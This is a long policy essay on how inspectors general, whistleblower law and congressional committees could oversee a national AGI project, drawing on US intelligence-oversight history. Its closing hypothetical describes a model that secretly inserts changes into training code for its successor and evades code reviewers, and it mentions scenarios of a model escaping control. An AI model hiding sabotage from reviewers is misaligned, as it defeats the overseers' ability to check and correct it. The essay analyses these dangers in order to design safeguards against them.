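### The Ukraine complaint, 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call in which President Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, took the full 14 days allowed to review the complaint, judged it credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it.

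Maguire did not forward the complaint. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the deadline did not apply because a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Maguire was in a difficult position, since the Justice Department's legal opinions normally bind other agencies and the complaint concerned the president he worked for. But Atkinson had told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, and the resulting pressure led to the release of its text on September 25, more than three weeks after the deadline. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him.

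Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. The law required 30 days' notice, so Trump gave it and put him on leave at once.

Congress closed both of these gaps in 2022. The U.S. Code now gives the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and it no longer limits urgent concerns to activities under the director's authority. The president may not put the inspector general on leave during the notice period except under special rules for someone who poses a threat in the workplace. These changes help, but nobody can sue a director who does not forward the complaint.

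The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) has since accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and two biased witnesses. The complainant had not been on the call, but the law required Atkinson to decide within two weeks whether the complaint appeared credible, not to prove it. The White House's own record of the call, released in September 2019, supported the complaint's main account of what Trump had said.

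### A complaint about the director, 2025

In May 2025 an employee filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had withheld access to classified information for political reasons, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The official then running the inspector general's office found that this allegation did not appear credible. The complaint did not reach the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence, until February 2, 2026, more than eight months after it was filed.

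The complainant's lawyer said Gabbard had held the complaint back while claiming to need a legal review (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Gabbard denied any wrongdoing and said she had handed it over at the proper time (Straight Arrow News, *Secret complaint and disputed timeline drive concerns about DNI Tulsi Gabbard*). The new inspector general, Christopher Fox, told Congress that the intelligence report at issue was the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint (KRDO).

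Senator Warner's office (2026) published a February 24 letter to Gabbard that quotes one of the reasons Fox gave for the delay. Gabbard had said that her acting general counsel never told her she still had to provide security guidance. When the inspector general has not found a complaint credible, the employee needs this guidance to approach the committees safely. The letter adds that, as far as the senator knew, the complainant still did not have it.

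Gabbard may have been right that she had missed no deadline. The seven-day deadline applies to complaints that the inspector general finds credible, and the law sets no time limit for giving security guidance. That makes the gap more serious, because a director can lawfully delay a complaint for months by not giving that guidance. The complaint may have had little merit, and its extreme secrecy was a reason for care, but neither justifies letting the person it accused control its route to Congress.

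The law governing the CIA partly deals with this conflict. If the CIA director decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence instead. But the CIA director decides whether a conflict exists, and no similar rule covers complaints about the director of national intelligence. In an AGI project, the inspector general should send complaints straight to the committees and give the project's director a copy. Standing security instructions, written before any complaint is made, would remove the other cause of delay.

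### When the danger is uncertain

Whistleblower laws were written with physical hazards and corrupt contracts in mind. A federal employee who reports a safety risk usually has to show a reasonable belief that it is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to protect the public. In her case, an appeals court held that a danger should not count if it could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions. Chambers eventually won and returned to work in 2011.

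An AI evaluator would have a much harder case. The evaluator might think there was a 3 percent chance that the next model would escape control, but be unable to say how or when. A judge might well call that risk speculative, even though it would be an extraordinary one to take. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks disagreement among experts may make such a danger hard to prove.

An urgent concern has a different definition, but an evaluator's complaint might not meet that one either, because it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If the project's leaders accepted the 3 percent figure and decided that beating China was worth it, the evaluator's objection might look like a policy disagreement. In one of the cases from 2026, the inspector general rejected a complaint partly because the employee had no first-hand knowledge of officials' intentions and was mostly speculating about their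 motives. That is a sensible way to treat an accusation of abuse of power, but it would be a bad way to treat a warning about a model, since nobody has first-hand knowledge of what a model intends.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Managers might object that nearly any technical quarrel could meet this test, and some weak employees would use it to avoid dismissal. But keeping such an employee costs the project a salary, and silencing someone with a valid warning could do far more harm. The wider protection could apply only to warnings given to people cleared to hear them, such as the inspector general, the board and the committees, so it would not excuse leaks to the press. Employees should also have to give the evidence for their belief, which would help the recipient.

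Employees who use a dissent channel might not be protected either. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles many federal whistleblower cases, has called the question "untested", according to Hastings-Woodhouse. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants Congress to name dissent channels in the law. Without that change, an engineer who followed the project's own procedure could have less protection than one who went to the inspector general.

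### Contractors

Many of the people working on a national AGI project would probably be employed by companies. A 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects whistleblowers at most government contractors and uses the same "substantial and specific" test. It excludes contractors who work for intelligence agencies. They have a separate protection, which the executive branch enforces itself.

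Complainants can also go to the wrong inspector general. One of the seven complaints of 2025 and 2026 accused a defense contractor of misusing top secret information. Because the complainant's employer was not a contractor to an intelligence agency, the inspector general could not consider the complaint an urgent concern and passed it to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An AI company's engineer might face the same obstacle if the project belonged to a part of the Pentagon or the Energy Department outside the intelligence community.

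The government can end a contractor's career without dismissing anyone. In another case, a contractor alleged that two officials had cut off access to computer systems, recommended ending the contract and blocked a polygraph test in retaliation for earlier disclosures. The inspector general did not substantiate the allegation, and the officials may have had good reasons. However, the case has a 2023 number and was closed in the six months to March 2026. Even if the allegation had been true, the contractor would have needed another source of income during the investigation.

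Appeals are slow too. A person who loses a reprisal case at an intelligence agency can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review panel. The office closed three such requests in that half-year and was still evaluating 28. At that rate, closing those 28 would take more than four years. An AGI project could protect its staff sooner by keeping a complainant's pay and clearance in place until someone outside the chain of command decided the case.

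### Detention and surveillance

In January 2003 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began reviewing the agency's secret detention program after officials told him that a prisoner had died and that interrogators had used unauthorized methods on another. Helgerson reported in May 2004 that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner at least 83 times and another 183 times, in ways that differed from what Justice Department lawyers had approved. He also found that the agency could not readily measure whether its harsh techniques worked.

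Helgerson wrote a remarkably frank report for an official who worked inside the CIA. George Tenet, the director, suspended the harsh techniques in June, but the agency resumed some of them that summer. The last waterboarding had taken place in March 2003, more than a year before Helgerson finished the report.

In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, had one of his aides examine Helgerson's office after some CIA officers complained that its investigations were slow and unfair. Inspectors general do need someone to check their work, but other inspectors general normally do this. The intelligence community's office, for example, finished such a review of the National Reconnaissance Office's auditors in March 2026. Hayden, however, was the head of the agency that Helgerson's office investigated, and members of Congress objected that his inquiry would intimidate the office. Helgerson accepted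 several changes in early 2008, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about his staff. He kept his post until he retired the following year, but his successors had learned that a critical report could lead to an investigation of their own office.

Hayden had earlier run the NSA. President George W. Bush authorized the agency to collect some Americans' communications without court warrants in October 2001, but its inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002. According to a later history by the inspector general's office, the inspector general believed the president had not allowed an earlier briefing, while Hayden thought it had not seemed appropriate before anyone knew whether the program would last. Even after the briefing, the vice president's lawyer refused to let the inspector general read the Justice Department's legal opinion on the program.

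This was a weak reason, because mistakes are especially likely in a new and temporary program. An AGI project would also begin as a small, uncertain effort that its founders wanted few people to know about. The president should have to brief the project's inspector general before the first large training run, and the inspector general should have the authority to read every legal opinion the project relies on.

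Five inspectors general published a joint account of the surveillance program in July 2009, nearly eight years after the program began. They thoroughly traced who authorized it, who knew about it and how the legal advice developed.

### The dismissals of January 2025

The president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but must send both houses of Congress "detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress strengthened this wording in 2022. For the CIA and intelligence community inspectors general, the notice goes only to the intelligence committees, so the public might not hear of it in time to object.

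On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately. They included those at the Defense and Energy Departments, two of the most likely hosts for an AGI project. The emails all cited "changing priorities", which did not meet the legal requirement to give reasons specific to each person. Trump's defenders argued that the Constitution lets him remove any such official without delay.

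Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, reasoning that he could send the proper notice and remove them again 30 days later. A president who wanted to remove an AGI project's inspector general just before an embarrassing report could therefore expect, at worst, to lose a lawsuit eight months later.

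Thirty days would matter more in an AGI project than the judge could assume in these cases, because an inspector general might finish a report in that time or hand the evidence to Congress. A founding law could require courts to reinstate inspectors general, with full access, for any of the thirty days they lost. It could also copy the intelligence community statute's rule on temporary replacements, under which the deputy takes over unless the president picks someone who already works in an inspector general's office. This would stop a president from giving the post to a White House aide, though a compliant deputy might be just as useful to the president.

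### Before the decision

Inspectors general are good at finding out what happened because they can question people under oath and compare what officials say now with what they wrote at the time. An AGI project would be well suited to this kind of investigation if it kept full records. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI, and for software that automatically reports suspicious behavior by AI systems to an oversight body. With such logs, an inspector general could do in days the kind of reconstruction that took Helgerson's office 16 months of interviewing people and reading cables.

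They are much worse at stopping a technical decision. They recommend and report, and the leaders decide.

Inspectors general can still act quickly when the question is simple and the deadline is fixed. In early 2026 a hotline tip led the intelligence community's inspector general to inspect the office that keeps Gabbard's headquarters working in an emergency. The inspectors wanted results before the president's State of the Union address on February 24, so they reported problems as they found them. Officials fixed several before the speech.

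At each checkpoint in an AGI project, a few of the inspector general's investigators could check that the results in the safety case matched the original logs, that the builders had reported every test they ran, and that every dissent and complaint had reached the board. The evaluators and the board would still judge whether the model was safe. The investigators could finish most of their checks in the week before the vote. If the law barred the project from passing a checkpoint until the inspector general had signed a statement confirming these three points, the project's leaders would have a reason to answer requests for records promptly.

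## Giving the legislature access

The evaluators, outside reviewers and inspector general of a national AGI project would need someone else to report to when the president did not want to hear a finding. Congress is the obvious choice, because the president cannot dismiss its members and the project could not run for long without the money it appropriates. But the president has to tell only eight of its 535 voting members about some of the most secret operations.

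### Who in Congress may know

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, and the president must keep both informed of what the intelligence agencies do. The rules are most detailed for covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each one in a written "finding" and normally report it to both committees before the operation begins.

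The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes the main exception. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital American interests, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this exception in 1980, after President Jimmy Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without first telling either committee. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents who feared leaks could at least tell a few members.

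Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both full committees or tell all their members why the restriction should continue.

Military programs have separate rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, the secretary of defense reports to the defense committees every year on the cost and milestones of each special access program, and can't start a new one until 30 days after notifying them. The secretary may leave out details that would harm national security if included, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Programs handled this way are called "waived." The defense committees consist of six committees and subcommittees, so at most 12 members receive the details.

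| Kind of activity | Who in Congress learns the details |
|---|---|
| Most intelligence activities, including most covert actions | Both intelligence committees |
| The most sensitive covert actions | The Gang of Eight |
| Most military special access programs | The defense committees |
| Waived special access programs | At most 12 committee leaders |

Training a model is not a covert action, so the Gang of Eight exception shouldn't apply to an AGI project. An administration might use it anyway. Dennis Blair, a director of national intelligence under President Obama, told the Senate committee that neither the NSA's warrantless surveillance nor the CIA's detention program had been a covert action, so briefings on them should not have been restricted. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the public record was inconsistent about the detention program.

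The project would more likely be a waived special access program. The rules are nearly the same in the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), but the U.S. Code lets the NNSA's head waive the 30-day wait as well. The Energy Department would be the best home for the project's inspector general, but the NNSA gives Congress slightly less protection than the Pentagon does.

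A 2021 amendment bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, according to the U.S. Code. It isn't obvious how this fits with the secretary's power to waive details. The project's founding law should settle this by naming the committees that must receive every safety assessment.

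### What members can do with the information

An ordinary member of an intelligence committee can question witnesses, read documents in a secure room and ask cleared staff for help. Leaders who receive restricted briefings can do much less. Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained in 2006 that these leaders "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. The Congressional Research Service (2019) likewise describes restricted briefings with no written record.

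These limits would be especially damaging for an AGI project. Without notes, a senator might not notice that the evaluators' wording had changed since the last briefing, and would need an expert to know whether the new tests could have detected deception.

Some of the limits are customs. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* quotes the Congressional Research Service's view that arguably no law restricts what the committee leaders may tell their own members. But a leader who ignored the custom might receive less information next time. In 2009 the House committee tried to take control of restricted briefings from the president. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for weaker rules in 2010.

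The leaders also cannot stop a covert action by voting against it, though they can object to the president in private. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor of Congress, but a senator who described the project there would also reveal it to China.

Congress's control of funding gives the committees more power. The CIA can begin a covert action from a reserve fund without asking Congress, but it generally has to ask Congress every year to refill the fund. An AGI project would soon outgrow such a reserve because it would need billions of dollars for chips and electricity. Congress can also attach secret conditions to funding. The annual intelligence bill incorporates a classified schedule of spending that has the force of law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year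 2027* (2026). A similar secret provision could forbid spending on the next training run until the committees had received the evaluators' report.

This depends on knowing where the money goes. In July the House intelligence committee complained that agencies had left a "significant" amount of their funding out of the budget documents they sent to Congress, and that only one had ever received a clean financial audit (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026).

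Congress's access also depends on the project having to come back for money. The Trump administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through budget reconciliation, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The Pentagon says it gives more flexibility for large, one-time investments. That is a fair argument for buildings, but a project that received several years' money at once could ignore Congress until the money ran out. Annual funding would give the committees a regular chance to ask for the latest assessment before approving more.

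### Paying for the atomic bomb

For more than a year, the Army paid for the Manhattan Project largely from general accounts. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told three House leaders about the bomb and asked for their help. A few senators heard the same in June. The leaders got the money through Congress without explaining its purpose to their colleagues. By the end of the war, the project had cost about $2 billion.

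In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, started asking about the project's huge plant at Hanford. Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman did. He did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until April 25, 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

Supporters of restricted briefings can fairly point out that the leaders kept the secret. But the leaders agreed to pay for the bomb without any independent means of judging its cost, its safety or whether it would work. A few congressional leaders could approve a secret AGI project in the same way, perhaps as part of a public budget for data centres. Most members who voted for the money would not know the project existed.

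### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war Congress gave itself much stronger oversight of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and lasted until 1977. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could write bills, which joint committees usually can't, and it had a small professional staff with access to nuclear secrets.

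The joint committee did its best work on safety by visiting sites in person. In late 1960 some of its members toured bases in Europe where allied forces kept American nuclear weapons, with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American soldier. The committee pressed for locks that would stop anyone from using the weapons without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

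But the joint committee was also one of the strongest supporters of nuclear technology. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to build the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The committee kept pressing for a nuclear-powered bomber, on which the government spent about $1 billion before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. William Borden, the committee's former staff director, wrote the 1953 letter that accused J. Robert Oppenheimer of probably being a Soviet agent and helped bring about the loss of his clearance. By the 1970s critics were accusing the committee of protecting the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee.

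An AGI committee could easily develop the same way. Members would seek seats because they cared about beating China or had data centres in their states, and they would spend years hearing about the project's successes from its leaders. They might press the evaluators to hurry.

The joint committee's structure is still worth copying. A single committee could see the whole of an AGI project, which would otherwise be divided among the intelligence, armed services, appropriations and energy committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee already complains that separate military and intelligence compartments "impede oversight" of space programs. To make the new committee less likely to become a promoter of the project, Congress could limit how long members serve, give the minority party its own experts and leave the project's budget to another committee.

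### An estimate few members read

In October 2002, before the Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorize war, members of Congress could read the full classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, including its dissents, in secure rooms. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the estimate's five-page summary.

Senators are busy, and many had probably already decided how to vote. Reading in a secure room also means leaving staff and notes behind. A 200-page safety case for an AI model would be harder to read than the Iraq estimate, and fewer members would be able to judge it. A law that only let every member read the assessment might therefore change little. The committee's staff would have to read it for them, and the evaluators would have to brief members in person, with the dissenters present.

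### Briefings on surveillance

The NSA's warrantless surveillance program had the opposite problem, because most members didn't know there was anything to read. Officials first briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees in October 2001, the month the program began, but kept it secret from most other members until the press revealed it in December 2005.

Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing in July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not show it to his staff. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult anyone, he could not fully evaluate the program or endorse it. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, and the program continued.

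Defenders of restricted briefings point out that a worried leader can complain to the president or try to cut off the money. Rockefeller did complain, but to cut off the money he would have had to persuade colleagues to stop funding something he could not describe to them. Meanwhile, the administration could say it had informed Congress. A member of the Gang of Eight who heard about a dangerous model would be in the same position, and would be even less likely to understand the evidence alone.

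Wider access might not have ended the surveillance. Once the full Congress debated it, members voted in 2008 to authorize much of it under court supervision. But they could hear legal and technical advice, and voters could see what they had decided.

### The Senate's detention study

The CIA told only the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee about its secret detention program until September 2006, when President Bush was about to announce it publicly. In 2009 the committee began studying the program. Over the next several years its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records.

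The committee's majority concluded that the harsh interrogation techniques had not been an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but disputed several of the majority's conclusions, and most of the committee's Republicans also disagreed. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. The full report, more than 6,000 pages long, remains secret.

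The staff worked in a building the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA supplied. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents or pages that the staff had already been able to see. The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that seemed to support some of their criticisms, and took part of one back to the Senate. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that his officers had searched the staff's side of the system.

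The CIA said it was investigating a possible security breach, because it had not meant to give the committee the review. It also asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the staff. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, accused the CIA of intimidation and possibly breaking the law. In July 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department charged no one, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment.

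Congressional staff examining an AGI project would probably have to work inside its buildings too, because no sensible project would send its model to the Capitol. But they should keep their notes on computers that only Congress controls. Someone outside the project should also hold a list of every file the staff have been able to open, so that the staff could prove it if a file disappeared.

### What the current bills would do

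Congress has started to ask the Pentagon about AGI. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a steering committee of senior officials to write a policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that this committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of June 30, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law did not require an announcement.

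The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year in the department and systems used only for research or testing. A secret AGI model might fall under both exclusions. Basumallik and colleagues note that the most powerful systems could be available to only a few people.

Several bills for fiscal 2027 deal with AI, but none of the provisions below would create an independent assessment of an AGI project.

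| Bill | What it would require | How far it would help with an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Senate intelligence bill | Reports to the intelligence committees on new uses of AI before deployment | It covers only intelligence agencies, and training may not count as use |
| House intelligence bill | A chief AI officer, and the full cost of every national intelligence program | The officer would also be in charge of spreading AI |
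| Senate defense bill | Rules for autonomous weapons and military AI that stress human judgement | It concerns how the military uses AI more than how developers build it |

The reports in the Senate intelligence bill would be the most useful of these. They would have to describe the risks of each new use, ways to reduce those risks and plans for future testing, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) says the Senate defense bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill's sponsors were not simply trying to slow it down.

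The Senate intelligence bill would also give inspectors general seven days to tell a whistleblower how to approach the committees securely. This addresses one cause of the delay over the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. But the committee voted nine to eight against a broader whistleblower amendment from Senator Ron Wyden.

None of this is certain to become law. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

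### Seeing into two black boxes

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer, describes two barriers to oversight. Secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how security agencies reach decisions, and the officials who use an AI model may not know why it gave a particular answer. A committee could therefore have access to every compartment of an AGI project and still not understand what the model was doing. It would also need evaluators to explain the model.

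Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with presidential approval and notice to Congress. This would make it harder for a president to claim ignorance afterwards. But if Congress also copied the Gang of Eight exception, notice of the most dangerous uses would probably go only to the people least able to examine them.

Forethought wants Congress to make logs of government AI use official federal records, so that staff could not lawfully delete them at will. Contracts between AI companies and agencies often require the company to keep no data, so the government's copy might be the only one. A committee could use such logs to check whether the project had used a model before its assessment was complete. But the logs might contain millions of entries, and a committee would need AI to search them.

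Forethought's proposed software for flagging suspicious AI behaviour could reduce this work. Its warnings might go to congressional committees or to a body like the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. But suppose the project's models carried out a million tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand. A committee would receive 1,000 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

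The inspector general's staff should sort the alerts and pass the serious ones to the committee, which should also see the total and be able to inspect any alert. The committee would also need to know how sensitive the software is. Otherwise the project's leaders could reduce the number of alerts by adjusting the software instead of fixing the models.

Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. Because GAO works for Congress, the president can't order it to stop. But intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, and a 2011 directive lets them withhold some information about sources, methods and operations. In its report, the Senate committee orders a GAO audit of intelligence support for vetting visa applications, so GAO can work in this field when a committee insists. Congress would have to give GAO access to an AGI project by law and pay for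 technical staff. GAO could then check how the project spent its money and whether it followed its procedures, while specialists tested the models.

Letting employees speak directly to Congress is quicker than any audit and doesn't depend on someone designing the right log. It would help most if each committee had technical staff with security clearances ready to listen. If an engineer explained a training flaw to a lawyer with no AI background, the lawyer might be sympathetic but take no action.

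AI companies are offering help as well. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. OpenAI argues that small teams using methods designed for paper records can't review systems working at machine speed. It also wants reviewers to be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, and says the oversight bodies would control the evidence and the findings.

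OpenAI is probably right about the workload, but it has an interest in the answer because it sells AI to the government and might be a contractor under review in a national project. Credits would encourage congressional staff to depend on OpenAI's products, even when they were reviewing an OpenAI model. OpenAI says it will make the tools work with other companies' models "where feasible". Congress would do better to buy its own tools from several suppliers and use the free training where it helps.

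### Leaks and presidential control

The executive branch's oldest objection is that members of Congress leak, and some have. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. A careless remark about an AGI project's new training method could help China catch up. Members of Congress also don't go through the background checks that staff do.

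Members would not need the most dangerous secrets, however. They could learn that a model had failed a test for deception without access to its weights or code. Restricting what Congress knew about the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from getting its most valuable information from people inside the project, such as the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Adding a dozen members and a few cleared experts seems reasonable when the project might employ thousands.

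Presidents also argue that the Constitution puts them in charge of the armed forces and of classified information, and that officials won't give frank advice if Congress can demand it later. These arguments have some merit. The Supreme Court also held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't veto an executive decision except by passing a law, so it could not give one of its committees the vote at a checkpoint. But Congress can pass a law requiring an assessment and a waiting period, or refuse to pay for the next stage.

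On November 20 President Trump ordered all federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress, and to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose their contracts and future government work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). That week the White House counsel also told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

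The White House says the order protects confidential information and stops members of Congress from harassing companies. Critics note that it came just before Democrats take over the committees. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, argues that a company could risk its government business by answering Congress without telling the administration, or risk contempt proceedings by defying a valid subpoena (IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information*). No court has yet ruled on the order.

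If the order still applied when a national AGI project began, the White House would learn of every question a committee sent to the companies building the model. Congress could use the project's founding law to require contractors to give safety assessments and test results directly to the committees. Executive privilege protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations, and test results are hardly deliberations. A president might still refuse to share them on national security grounds, and the courts could take years to decide, so the law should also withhold funding for further training until the committees have the results.

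## Testing the safeguards together under pressure

Congress can withhold money for a project's next training run, but the project's leaders may need only days to decide to use a model they have already finished. The evaluators, board, outside reviewers, inspector general and committees would all have to act within those days, while the same few leaders pressured each of them. No government has tried these safeguards together on an AI project, so a hypothetical case has to substitute for a real test.

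### A finding two weeks before internal use

Suppose a national AGI project has trained a model to help its staff with AI research, and the board will vote in two weeks on whether the staff may start using it. In 6 of 200 test runs, the model hides a change in the code for training another model, and the project's code reviewers miss it. This ability is especially dangerous because the model's job would include writing code for its own successor. The evaluators don't know why the model makes these changes and ask for six weeks to find out.

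Intelligence officials think the leading Chinese laboratory is four months behind. The director wants to go ahead and has reasonable arguments: the tests were artificial, the reviewers now know what to look for, and a six-week delay would use up about a third of the lead. But the director has promised the president a working model this quarter, which makes it hard for the director to judge those arguments fairly.

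Suppose too that Congress has written strong safeguards into law. The evaluators report to the president and Congress at the same time. Four of the board's five members must agree before a model passes a checkpoint. The outside reviewers already have clearances. Someone with authority must answer any dissent within ten working days, and the inspector general must certify the records before the vote.

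### How the director could get approval

The director could begin by moving the logs of the six runs into a new compartment, arguing that a spy could learn from them how to get past the project's code reviewers. This is a real risk, but the move would also stop the evaluators from finishing their work. The inspector general could respond fastest, by opening the logs with an existing login and telling the board the same day what the evaluators couldn't see. In a Pentagon project, the secretary of defense could block the inspector general, and Congress might not learn why for 60 days. The board could still vote no until its members saw the logs, because the builders have to prove that the model is safe.

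Narrowing the question would be harder to spot. The director might accept the finding and ask only whether the model is safe for 40 vetted researchers who check every line it writes. The evaluators might honestly answer that it probably is, and the director could widen its use later. An inspector general would find every record accurate, and the evaluators might see no reason to dissent.

The board could deal with this in time only if the law already listed what a safety case must cover, including likely later uses. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve internal use for only some purposes, so it could allow work that never touches training code and require another vote for the rest. She also wants each safety case to include a plan for dangers that appear after internal use begins. A president could disable this safeguard by appointing members willing to consider only the narrow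 question.

The director's summary for the president might say, truthfully, that the model had made undesirable code changes in a few artificial tests and that reviewers had since tightened their procedures. But the president wouldn't learn from it that the model had hidden the changes or that nobody understood why. The evaluators' full report would reach the White House the same day, with any dissent on its first page. An aide could still brief the president aloud without mentioning that the model had hidden the changes or that nobody could explain it. Nobody in the executive branch could edit the copy that went to Congress, so a committee member could ask the president about whatever the aide had left out.

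The director could also look for a friendlier assessor. If the model makes hidden changes in 3 percent of runs, a second team would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing none in 50 runs, and a 54 percent chance in 20. The director could order several short tests and submit the cleanest. This should be prevented by the inspector general, who must certify that the builders reported every test they ran.

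The builders could also bypass the evaluators by training the model on the six bad runs until it stopped making such changes, then presenting it as fixed. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour and lead to deception. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. The retrained model would have a different fingerprint, so the board would know that the evaluators had tested another version.

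Only the president could remove the inspector general, and the law requires 30 days' notice, which would not end until after the vote. This helps only if the president obeys that law.

Suppose the president has already told congressional leaders that the model will start work on the first of the month. The evaluators and outside reviewers could only offer unwanted advice. But the model could not legally be used unless four board members voted for it. The president could order staff to use it without a vote, but hundreds of researchers would then know about the illegal order.

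The table rates each safeguard against each route of pressure, assuming that it has the powers described above. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Board | Evaluators' report | Outside reviewers | Recorded dissent | Inspector general | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying access | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some help | Strong | Some help |
| Narrowing the question | Strong | Weak | Some help | Weak | Weak | Some help |
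| Softening the summary | Some help | Strong | Some help | Strong | Some help | Strong |
| Replacing or bypassing the assessor | Some help | Weak | Some help | Some help | Strong | Some help |
| Deciding beforehand | Strong | Weak | Weak | Some help | Weak | Some help |
| Time needed | Two weeks, to the vote | Same day | Days, or months without clearances | Up to ten working days | Same day for records, a week for the certificate | Hours to hear, often months to act |
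| Who could disable it | The president, through appointments | The president, by dismissing the head of evaluation | Whoever controls clearances | Anyone who briefs leaders without it | The president, or the secretary at the Pentagon | The president, in part, by restricting briefings |

When the safety question is too narrow, outside reviewers are a better safeguard than the evaluators because they are freer to say that it is the wrong question. When a decision has already been made, a dissent helps somewhat because the project cannot pass the checkpoint until someone responds to it, but a manager determined to proceed can always write a response.

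Each route has at least one strong safeguard against it, but the president could disable or weaken almost all of these safeguards, directly or through officials who answer to the White House. Congress is the main exception, though the president can restrict what its members hear.

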